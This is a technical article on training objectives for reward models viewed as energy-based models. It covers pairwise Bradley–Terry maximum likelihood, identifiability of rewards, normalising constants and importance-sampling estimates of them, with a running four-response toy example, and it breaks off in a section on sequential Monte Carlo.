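# Training objectives for energy-based reward models beyond pairwise maximum likelihood

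## Reward functions read as energies

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the reward r(x,y), which should be higher for better responses. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can pick the better of two answers, so developers of language models train the reward model on many such choices. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes the result as an overall notion of goodness inferred from preference data, so nobody has to grade each dimension of quality separately.

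The reward can also be treated as an energy, in the sense used in statistical physics, by reversing its sign so that E(x,y) = −r(x,y). Good responses then have low energy, and the energies of all possible responses define a probability distribution in which low-energy responses are likely. This distribution depends on the energy of every possible response, but the usual training loss compares only two responses at a time. The alternative training objectives that researchers have proposed differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch.

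### Learning a reward from comparisons

An influential early demonstration came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the true reward of the task. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, a network learned to predict reward from those comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm improved the agent against the prediction. To connect rewards with choices they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two responses it reads

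P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

For language models the recipe is short. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into one number. They run the network on the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and minimise

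−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

This loss is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal, 0.313 when the chosen response leads by one unit and 0.049 when it leads by three. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues noted that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined", and normalized them to zero mean and constant spread before using them.

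The formula rests on assumptions that annotators often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward, and comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who the annotator is. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Without this adjustment, a large enough gap in reward makes a wrong choice almost impossible, but people slip at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is.

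### From a reward to a distribution

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from a language model and return the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model so that its responses typically receive higher rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, π, and the model it started from is the reference policy, π_ref.

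Because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, maximizing reward alone can produce unnatural text that the original model would almost never produce (*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, 2026). Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π_ref. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

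For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The best possible policy follows in a few lines. Write r as β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it one:

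π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π* back in gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and β log Z(x) is the highest value any policy can reach.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines an energy-based model as a distribution proportional to exp(−E). In an equivalent "residual" form, a base distribution multiplies the exponential. When β = 1, π* is exactly a residual energy-based model with base distribution π_ref, energy E = −r and normalising constant, or partition function, Z(x). Other values of β divide the energy, as temperature does in physics. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) stresses that this form comes from the objective and not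 from any particular training algorithm. However, π* is the optimum over all possible distributions, and a network trained on a finite number of samples may not reach it.

A toy case makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | True reward r | Energy E | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.205 |
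| B | 0.30 | 1 | −1 | 0.815 | 0.334 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | −2 | 1.108 | 0.454 |
| D | 0.05 | −1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 2.442 (before rounding), and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The reference policy scores 0.55 on the objective J. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.90, so it scores 0.10, which is lower than the reference policy. The optimum π* scores log Z = 0.89.

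The most probable response under π* need not be the one with the highest reward. At β = 2 the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.349, 0.345 and 0.285, so A is the most probable although C has the lowest energy. The energy orders responses by the ratio of their probability under π* to their probability under π_ref, whereas ranking them by π* alone would also reflect how probable they already were under π_ref.

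Best-of-n sampling also defines an energy-based model. Dai and Du show that, if rewards have no ties, the response it returns follows the distribution n π_ref(y|x) F(r(x,y))ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the fraction of the reference policy's responses with a reward below r. The energy is −log F and the temperature is 1/(n − 1), so drawing more samples lowers the temperature. In the toy case, best of four returns C with probability 0.478 and B with probability 0.431.

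### Explicit and implicit rewards

The formula for π* also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the reward in the pairwise loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) and trains the policy parameters θ directly, without a separate reward model. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the trained policy's implicit reward, as distinct from an explicit reward, which is the output of a network built to produce it.

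In the toy case, the implicit rewards for π* are −0.89, 0.11, 1.11 and −1.89. Each is the true reward minus log Z, so all the rewards shift by the same constant and the differences between them are unchanged. The shift is fixed because probabilities must sum to one, which requires the implicit reward's normalising constant to equal 1. An explicit reward model has no such constraint, and pairwise training determines its rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

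### What a loss normalises over

Z(x) is easy to compute for four responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) accordingly treats exact computation as infeasible in most cases. Most of the losses in this literature avoid the full sum by dividing by something smaller. A loss may normalise over

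- all responses, as π* does;
- a short list of candidates, typically one good response and several negatives, which are responses whose energy the loss pushes up;
- a single pair, as the Bradley–Terry loss does;
- the possible values of the reward, with the response held fixed.

For response C in the toy case, with the true rewards and β = 1, these choices give quite different quantities.

| Normalised over | Denominator | Resulting value for C |
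|---|---|---|
| All four responses | 0.50e⁰ + 0.30e¹ + 0.15e² + 0.05e⁻¹ = 2.442 | Probability 0.454 |
| The list B, C, D | e¹ + e² + e⁻¹ = 10.475 | Probability 0.705 |
| The pair B, C | e¹ + e² = 10.107 | Probability 0.731 |
| Possible rewards of C | An integral over the number line | A curve over rewards, with no other response in it |

The first row weights each response by π_ref. The list and the pair count each candidate once, as a loss typically does with responses that have already been sampled. Dai and Du give the example of BBox-Adapter, a small language model that ranks sentences written by a larger one behind a commercial interface. Its training contrasts responses from the target domain with negatives written by the larger model. The larger model is both the base distribution and the source of the negatives, so its probabilities cancel and training doesn't require them.

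A response outside the list or the pair has no effect on the loss at that training step. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives D a reward of 4 instead of −1. The probability that C beats B stays at 0.731, so the loss on that pair does not change, even though the probability of C under the full distribution drops from 0.454 to 0.215. A comparison that includes D would expose the mistake, but if annotators compare pairs of independent draws from π_ref, D appears in only about one pair in ten. In a realistic space of responses, most texts appear in no pair.

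*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) holds the response fixed and learns a distribution over the reward that response should receive, so it normalises over reward values. Its energy measures how well a reward fits the response. It does not compare responses, and E = −r does not hold.

Papers on both kinds of model use the term "energy-based", and surveys group them together. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) lists Lochab and Zhang's method under the same heading as residual models that assign an energy to whole texts, and energy-based transformers, which learn an energy for how well generated text matches its context. A result about one of these does not carry over to another without an argument, so readers first need to know what the denominator of an "energy-based" loss sums over.

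### What a well-behaved energy function would do

At minimum, a learned energy should be lower for better responses. This ordering is also enough for best-of-n sampling on reliable data, because any increasing transformation of the reward, such as doubling or cubing it, leaves the same response ranked first.

KL-regularised training needs more from the reward function because it uses the size of the gaps between rewards. Doubling every reward in the toy case has the same effect on π* as halving β, and it raises the probability of C from 0.454 to 0.750. Developers normally set one β for all prompts. If a gap of one unit reflects a slight preference on one prompt and an overwhelming one on another, the same β will let the policy move too far from the reference policy on the first prompt or keep it too close on the second. The reward scale should therefore be stable across prompts, and preferably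 across training runs too.

The energy should also not be low for bad responses, as the mistaken reward for D shows. With β = 1, the optimal policy under that reward model gives D a probability of 0.53, up from 0.05 under π_ref. The average learned reward rises from 0.80 to 2.71, while the average true reward falls from 0.55 to 0.06. Best-of-n sampling is also prone to this over-optimisation, returning D in 19% of cases with four samples and in 96% with sixty-four. Dai and Du observe that the temperature limits exploitation of an inaccurate reward. Raising β to 5 holds D to 9%, but it also holds C to 19%, barely above its starting probability. Because a stronger penalty suppresses both good and bad departures from the reference policy, a better energy function would be useful.

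Experiments seldom measure these properties directly. Some test the order using RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, by checking whether the model ranks the known better response in each pair higher. But many papers on preference losses train a policy and report its win rate, the share of prompts on which a human or another language model prefers its response to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4 as a judge for part of their evaluation.

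A win rate is good evidence about the text a policy produces, but much weaker evidence about the policy's implicit reward, because the judge sees only what the policy tends to write. In the toy case, moving 2.25 percentage points of π*'s probability from A to D changes the implicit reward of D to −0.51 and that of A to −1.01, so D, the worst response, now ranks above A. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards, the win rate against π_ref falls only from 63.6% to 63.2%, a change too small to detect in most evaluations. With an explicit reward model, the evidence is even more indirect, because the win rate also depends on β, the reinforcement learning algorithm and how long it ran.

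## What pairwise maximum likelihood settles and what it leaves free

Summed over a set of comparisons, the pairwise loss is

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

and minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation: the best reward function is the one under which the Bradley–Terry model makes the annotators' actual choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Whatever the differences leave open, the loss leaves open too, and how much that is depends on who compared what with what.

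### The gradient, and the constants that cancel

Write Δ for the gap r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). For one comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters θ is

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) [∇r(x,y_w) − ∇r(x,y_l)] = (1 − σ(Δ)) [∇E(x,y_w) − ∇E(x,y_l)].

A step of gradient descent lowers the energy of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one, with the same weight, 1 − σ(Δ), on both. Here Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the weight is the probability that the current model assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. The weight is 0.88 when the rejected response's reward is two units higher, 0.5 when the rewards are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is three units higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to hard-example mining, since pairs that the model already orders with confidence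 hardly affect training.

The gradient involves only the two responses being compared, and it doesn't include the normalising constant Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry probability, as it does in DPO. A constant c(x) added to every reward for a prompt cancels as well. For β = 1, the implied distribution is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)) / Z(x). Adding c(x) multiplies both exp(r(x,y)) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)), so this distribution doesn't change either. The choice of c(x) doesn't affect best-of-n sampling or the optimum of KL-regularised training.

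The per-prompt offset that pairwise maximum likelihood leaves free matters when rewards are compared across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a pool of training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used each of six open reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, to select 454 of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. The selected responses had a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each reward the model's average reward on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

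The largest drop came from a model trained on pairwise preferences. Its prompt-level constants evidently carried information about quality, although its training objective did not require this. Training can also be designed to supply that information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a controlled comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, using ratings instead of choices. Removing the part of the loss that fixes each prompt's mean reward raised accuracy within prompts slightly, from 75.3% to 76.1% of pairs, but made the selected responses 0.12 points worse.

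### When a finite estimate exists

If comparisons are plentiful and the results are mixed, maximum likelihood determines the rewards up to the constant per prompt. L. R. Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. Treat each response to a prompt as an item with a free reward, and draw an arrow from i to j whenever i beat j at least once. A finite estimate exists, and is unique up to the constant, if and only if this directed graph is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from any item to any other by following arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the theorem in this form. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent condition in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, which is that however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

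Suppose the rewards move in a direction that does not shift them all equally. If the comparison graph is strongly connected, some item whose reward rises least has beaten an item whose reward rises more. As the rewards move further in that direction, the model's probability for that observed win approaches zero, and its term in the loss grows without limit. The loss therefore eventually rises in every direction except the common shift, and because it is convex, it has one minimum, up to that shift.

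In the toy case, the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and −1. Suppose annotators compare each pair among A, B and C a thousand times, and B beats A 731 times, C beats B 731 times and C beats A 881 times. The estimate then puts B one unit above A and C one unit above B, which matches their true rewards.

Suppose C had won every comparison. Any increase in r(C) would then lower the loss, so no finite reward minimises it. With a separate reward for each response, gradient descent widens the gap between a constant winner and a constant loser roughly as the logarithm of training time, so going from a gap of 5 to a gap of 10 takes about 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5. The gap when training stops therefore depends more on the learning rate and the stopping point than on how strongly anyone preferred C.

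This is the normal situation in reward modelling. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, each response appearing in one. Each pair is then a single arrow with no path back, so Ford's condition fails on every prompt. They contrast this with public leaderboards that rank language models, which the Bradley–Terry model suits well. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model.

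Linking all the items by comparisons does not guarantee that a maximum likelihood estimate exists, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes. Suppose C beat A and C beat B, and nobody compared A with B. The three are linked, but the data do not limit the gap between A and B in either direction. One can check Ford's condition only after the results are in. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, worked out every case by checking whether a chain of wins leads from one item to the other.

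| Chains of wins between i and j | Fitted probability that i beats j | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | Strictly between 0 and 1 | A and B after mixed results |
| From i to j only | Exactly 1 | C and A when C won every comparison |
| In neither direction | Arbitrary | A and B when each has only lost to C |

Statisticians can force a unique solution in several ways. Fang and colleagues list a ridge penalty, which discourages large rewards, and a Bayesian prior. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. Like the regularisers that developers add to reward models, these methods select among solutions that the comparisons alone cannot separate.

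### A response that nobody compared

The earlier example had a thousand comparisons for each pair among A, B and C. If no annotator ever saw D, the loss contains no term with r(D), so any value of r(D) fits the data as well as the true value of −1.

| r(D) | Loss on the comparisons | Z | Probability of C | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Lowest possible | 2.44 | 0.454 | 0.008 |
| 2 | The same | 2.79 | 0.397 | 0.132 |
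| 5 | The same | 9.84 | 0.113 | 0.754 |

With r(D) = 5, D contributes 0.05 × e⁵ = 7.42 to the sum, so the worst of the four responses gets about 75% of the probability in the implied distribution. The average true reward under that distribution is −0.45, compared with 0.55 under the reference policy before any training.

This differs from the constant that cancelled earlier. The comparisons among A, B and C don't fix their common level, and no comparison fixes the level of D. Dividing by Z cancels a shift that all four share, but a shift of D relative to the rest changes the distribution. In general, if the comparisons for a prompt fall into k groups with no comparisons between groups, k levels are free, and the k − 1 independent differences between them affect the distribution. When a real prompt has only two compared responses, those two form one group and every other possible text is a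 group of its own.

A ridge penalty gives D a finite, unique reward. If the penalty is very weak, it centres the other three rewards at −1, 0 and 1 and puts D at 0, level with B and above A, so the worst response ties for second. A single comparison would not help much either. If annotators compared D with B once and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, D would win with probability 0.12. Maximum likelihood would send D's reward to infinity if it won and to minus infinity if it lost. The error after a loss does less damage here because D is a bad response, but a good response that lost its only comparison would also get a reward of minus infinity.

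### What shared parameters add

A reward model is not a table with one free number per response. It computes all rewards with the same parameters, and this is why it can give a usable reward to a text that no annotator has read. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that r(x,y) = w · h(x,y), where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. With h held fixed, a gradient step of size η on one comparison changes the reward of D by

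η (1 − σ(Δ)) h(x,D) · (h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)).

So D's reward rises if D resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, where the representation determines what counts as resemblance. Sun and colleagues compare this to how sports analysts rate a team that has not played yet, using its line-up or budget.

How a reward model scores an unseen response depends on which features it uses to compare that response with the training responses. Suppose training responses A, B and C run to 100, 200 and 300 words and make zero, one and two correct points. An unseen response, D, runs to 600 words and makes one point, which is wrong. A network that computes reward as length in hundreds of words, minus one, gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and gives D a reward of 5. A network that counts correct points and subtracts wrong ones also gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but gives D −1.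 Both networks have the same pairwise loss on every comparison among A, B and C, so which one training produces depends on the pretrained representation, the initial weights and the optimiser. When a reward model does judge unseen responses sensibly, this is due to the architecture and its pretraining, not the pairwise loss.

Some of that credit is deserved, since the networks in *Poolwise*, for example, learned useful prompt-level constants even though these were unconstrained. But training can still leave the order partly unsettled. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a single configuration in the same experiments, the two versions ordered 15% to 19% of the pairs within prompts differently. Their models were small and learned from ratings as well as order, and many of the pairs were presumably close calls, so the figure does not carry over directly to large pairwise reward models.

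### Strong preferences and the third pair

Even when comparisons link all the responses, some inferred preferences are fragile. Let p_ij be the probability that response i beats response j. Because r_i − r_j = (r_i − r_k) + (r_k − r_j), the log-odds add up:

log[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)] = log[p_ik/(1 − p_ik)] + log[p_kj/(1 − p_kj)].

Two observed preferences therefore determine a third, unobserved one. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that a small change in one of the observed preferences can change the third a lot when the observed probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because a small change in probability there is a large change in log-odds.

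The paper's example has p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02. The log-odds are 4.60 and −3.89, which sum to 0.70, so i should beat j with probability 0.67. Two models could match p_kj exactly but miss p_ik by 1% in opposite directions, learning 0.9999 and 0.9801. For the unobserved pair i and j, the formula then gives 0.995 in the first model and 0.50 in the second. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first, which doesn't follow from its own equation, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) At the original values, the inferred probability changes about 22 times as fast as p_ik.

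A little luck in the annotators' choices can change the inferred probabilities substantially. Suppose they compare i with k a hundred times. If k wins once, the inferred probability that i beats j is 0.67. If k wins twice, it is 0.50. If k never wins, Ford's condition fails and the fitted probability is exactly 1. When the true probability that i beats k is 0.99, k wins no comparisons in about 37% of such samples and two in about 18%. The effect on the energies is just as large. Learning 0.9999 instead of 0.99 multiplies the weight of i relative to k in the implied distribution by 101.

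This problem is worse when preferences are more lopsided. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, p_ij changes more than twice as fast as p_ik over only about 7% of all combinations of the two probabilities, and more than ten times as fast over 0.3%. But annotators see many pairs in which one response is plainly better, so preference data may well concentrate in those regions. Weakening the strong preferences makes a model less sensitive, but the model then represents them less faithfully. Xu and Kankanhalli think this tradeoff is worthwhile for general-purpose models, though perhaps not for a model meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain.

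Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, the second was preferred to the third at rates ranging from 0 to 100%, and the first and third were never compared. The trained models' preference probabilities swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the data. Some of the jumps didn't occur where the theory predicts, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the language model's own biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment makes such abrupt shifts credible in practice, but it doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model causes them, and it tested policies rather than explicit reward models.

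### Cost and consistency

The pairwise loss, however, takes very little compute. Each comparison requires two evaluations of the reward network and one backward pass. Training needs no samples from the model's own distribution, no estimate of Z, and no noise distribution whose probabilities must be computed. Losses that use additional negatives, such as that of the energy-based preference model EPA, require evaluating more responses for each comparison.

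Pairwise maximum likelihood is also consistent when its assumptions hold and annotators compare enough pairs. Fang and colleagues consider items with separate rewards, where annotators compare each possible pair of n items with probability p. They report that every estimated reward converges to the true one as n grows, provided p is at least of the order of log(n)/n. This requirement is nearly as weak as possible, because below about that rate the comparisons would not link all the items. With a thousand items, the threshold means comparing each item with roughly seven others, up to a constant factor.

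For reward models with shared parameters, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the case in which the true reward is a linear function of d known features. They showed that the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gaps of the compared pairs shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The constant factor grows exponentially with the possible range of rewards. A comparison with reward gap Δ contributes σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) to the curvature of the loss, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.007 at a gap of five, so one-sided comparisons give poor estimates of the size of the gap.

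The bound covers only directions in which the compared responses differ, and Zhu and colleagues built a four-response example to show what can happen in other directions. The true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare the first response with the second many times, and the second with the third once. The second response is worse than the third but wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. Because of how the features are chosen, this one result makes the first response appear better than the fourth, which is the best. A policy that picks the highest estimated reward then loses at least one unit, and its expected loss stays above 0.1 however often annotators repeat the first comparison. The fourth response's own reward is estimated well even though nobody compared it, because the repeated comparison measures its only feature. Zhu and colleagues show that a more cautious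 estimate, which lowers the estimated rewards of poorly covered responses, avoids the failure.

Neural networks are harder to analyse. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear, but their bound for a finite dataset includes a term that more data does not remove. Sun and colleagues show that, for a multilayer perceptron on fixed embeddings, the error in predicted preference probabilities goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, as long as the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best possible fit. All these guarantees assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the model, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs annotators were likely to compare. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not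 remove that dependence.

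## The normalising constant over all possible responses

The pairwise loss leaves D's reward free because no term in it contains r(D). The likelihood of a whole response doesn't have this gap. For β = 1, an energy-based model gives an observed response y the probability

p_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(−E_θ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x), with Z_θ(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(−E_θ(x,y′)),

and every possible response adds a term to Z_θ(x). If the model gives D too low an energy, Z_θ(x) grows and the observed responses become less probable, so maximising the likelihood corrects the mistake. The difficulty is that the sum is enormous.

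### Why nobody adds up the terms

For texts of 100 tokens, the sum has the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ terms mentioned earlier, and it is still too large to compute for texts less than half as long. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) adds an energy function to a fixed language model and applies it to continuations of 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, which gives a sum of about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. A machine that had evaluated a billion continuations per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

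An ordinary language model also defines a probability for each of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, but it doesn't have to sum over them. It normalises over 50,000 options at each token, which makes the text probabilities sum to one and takes only five million terms per text. An energy function that scores the complete response doesn't split into steps like this, because computing the probability of the next token requires summing over every possible continuation.

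Being able to sample easily doesn't make the exact sum easy to compute. *Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (2012) proves that computing Z exactly is NP-hard when the outputs are cycles through subsets of a fixed set of points, even when an efficient algorithm can draw these cycles uniformly at random. Such samples can still be used to approximate Z.

Nor can training simply drop Z. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) gives the example of a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ, whose log-likelihood on n observations is

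−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − Σ xᵢ² / (2σ²).

As σ grows, the first term, which comes from Z, falls and the second, which comes from the energy, rises. The best σ is where the two balance. Without Z, the best σ would be infinite. A reward model trained only to raise the rewards of observed responses would fail in the same way, by giving every response an ever higher reward.

### The two terms of the gradient

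The negative log-likelihood of one response is E_θ(x,y) + log Z_θ(x) − log π_ref(y|x), and only the first two terms depend on θ. Differentiating log Z gives

∇log Z_θ(x) = (1/Z_θ(x)) Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(−E_θ(x,y′)) (−∇E_θ(x,y′)) = −Σ_y′ p_θ(y′|x) ∇E_θ(x,y′),

and therefore

∇[−log p_θ(y|x)] = ∇E_θ(x,y) − Σ_y′ p_θ(y′|x) ∇E_θ(x,y′).

A gradient descent step lowers the energy of the observed response and raises the average energy under the model's distribution. Each response's energy is pushed up in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that response.

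In the toy case with r(D) = 5, D holds about 75% of the probability. If the observed response is C and each response has its own free reward, a step of size η raises r(C) by 0.887η and lowers r(A), r(B) and r(D) by 0.051η, 0.083η and 0.754η. Most of the decrease is in r(D), although nobody has observed D. A pairwise step on C and B wouldn't change r(D).

The two terms cancel on average over the data when the model's distribution matches the distribution of the observed responses. If the energy function is flexible enough, matching the distributions determines the reward of every response the data distribution can produce, up to one constant per prompt.

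The rewards that the full likelihood recovers depend on where the data came from. Suppose a developer treats the winners of pairwise comparisons as the observed responses, and each comparison was between two independent draws from π_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y is the winner with probability 2 π_ref(y|x) w(y), where w(y) is its average chance of beating a draw from π_ref. The full likelihood therefore recovers log w(y) plus a constant, rather than r(y). In the toy case, setting A's reward to zero gives 0.44 for B, 0.71 for C and −0.64 for D, where the true rewards are 1, 2 and −1. The order stays the same because w increases with r, but the gaps shrink, so the same β would give a policy closer to π_ref.

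The second term of the gradient takes the most computation because it needs samples from p_θ, which changes with every update. Markov chains can supply these samples without knowing Z, since they use only energy differences. But according to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), a chain can take arbitrarily long to visit several separate regions of high probability. The paper also notes that if an approximate sampler never finds some region, the energy there can stay wrongly low.

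### Estimating Z from the reference policy

Z is also an average over the reference policy, the form in which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) writes it for a language model with an added energy. One can therefore draw n responses from π_ref and compute

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β).

This is importance sampling with draws from π_ref, and the weights wᵢ = exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β) correct for the difference between π_ref and the target. The average of Ẑ over repeated draws is exactly Z for any n. But the likelihood contains log Z, and by Jensen's inequality the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. When n is large, the shortfall is roughly Var(w)/(2nZ²).

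Deng and colleagues needed log Z to compare their model with ordinary language models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Their low estimate was Tₙ, the value of log Ẑ with n samples, and their high estimate was (2n − 1)Tₙ − 2(n − 1)Tₙ₋₁. To first order, the two estimates have errors of equal size in opposite directions. They stress that the true value lies between the estimates only when n is large enough, and they checked both at the last token of each text, where trying every word in the vocabulary gives the exact answer.

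The toy case shows what can happen when n is too small. With r(D) = 5 and β = 1, log Z is 2.29. Eight samples from π_ref miss D with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, although D accounts for most of Z. If the samples are four As, three Bs and a C, the low estimate of log Z is 0.89 and the high one is 1.01, so the bracket is narrow but far below the true value. If one of the As had been a D, Ẑ would have been 20.9, more than twice the true value of 9.84. Over many repetitions, log Ẑ averages about 1.65, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

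The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. It can mislead badly. The eight samples without D have an ESS of 4.7. Swapping one A for a D lowers it to 1.3, although the second set is the one that has found the most probable response. ESS measures how evenly the weight is spread over the samples in hand, and it can't register a response that isn't among them.

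A theoretical counterpart, n/(1 + χ²), avoids this problem by using the full distributions. Here 1 + χ² = Σ_y p_θ(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x). For eight samples, the counterpart is 4.4 under the true rewards and 0.7 with r(D) = 5. If it could be computed exactly, there would be no need to estimate Z.

Reward differences that are large relative to β make the problem much worse. If the rewards of π_ref's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the theoretical effective sample size from n samples is n exp(−s²/β²). That is 37% of n when s = β, 1.8% when s = 2β and about one sample in 8,000 when s = 3β. With s = 1 and β = 0.1, it is below 10⁻⁴³ of n. Real rewards aren't exactly normal, but the formula shows why plain sampling from π_ref works poorly when the KL penalty is weak.

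Estimates of the gradient have the same weakness. Weighting the eight samples by wᵢ/Σwⱼ gives an estimate of the second term, but in two batches out of three that estimate gives D no weight. On average D gets about 0.30 of the weight, when it should get 0.75. This underweighting can be useful at generation time. Deng and colleagues generate text by drawing several candidates from the language model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(−E). With eight candidates, they would return D 30% of the time, so a small sample gives some protection against a mistaken energy. During training, however, the underweighting leaves the mistake mostly uncorrected.

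### Carrying samples from one update to the next

The model may drift far from π_ref over a training run, but it moves only a little at each step. Cuin, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this by keeping one population of weighted samples throughout training. After each parameter update, the algorithm moves the samples with a Markov chain step and adjusts their weights. For one standard choice of step, the adjustment is

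Wᵢ ← Wᵢ exp(E_old(yᵢ) − E_new(yᵢ)),

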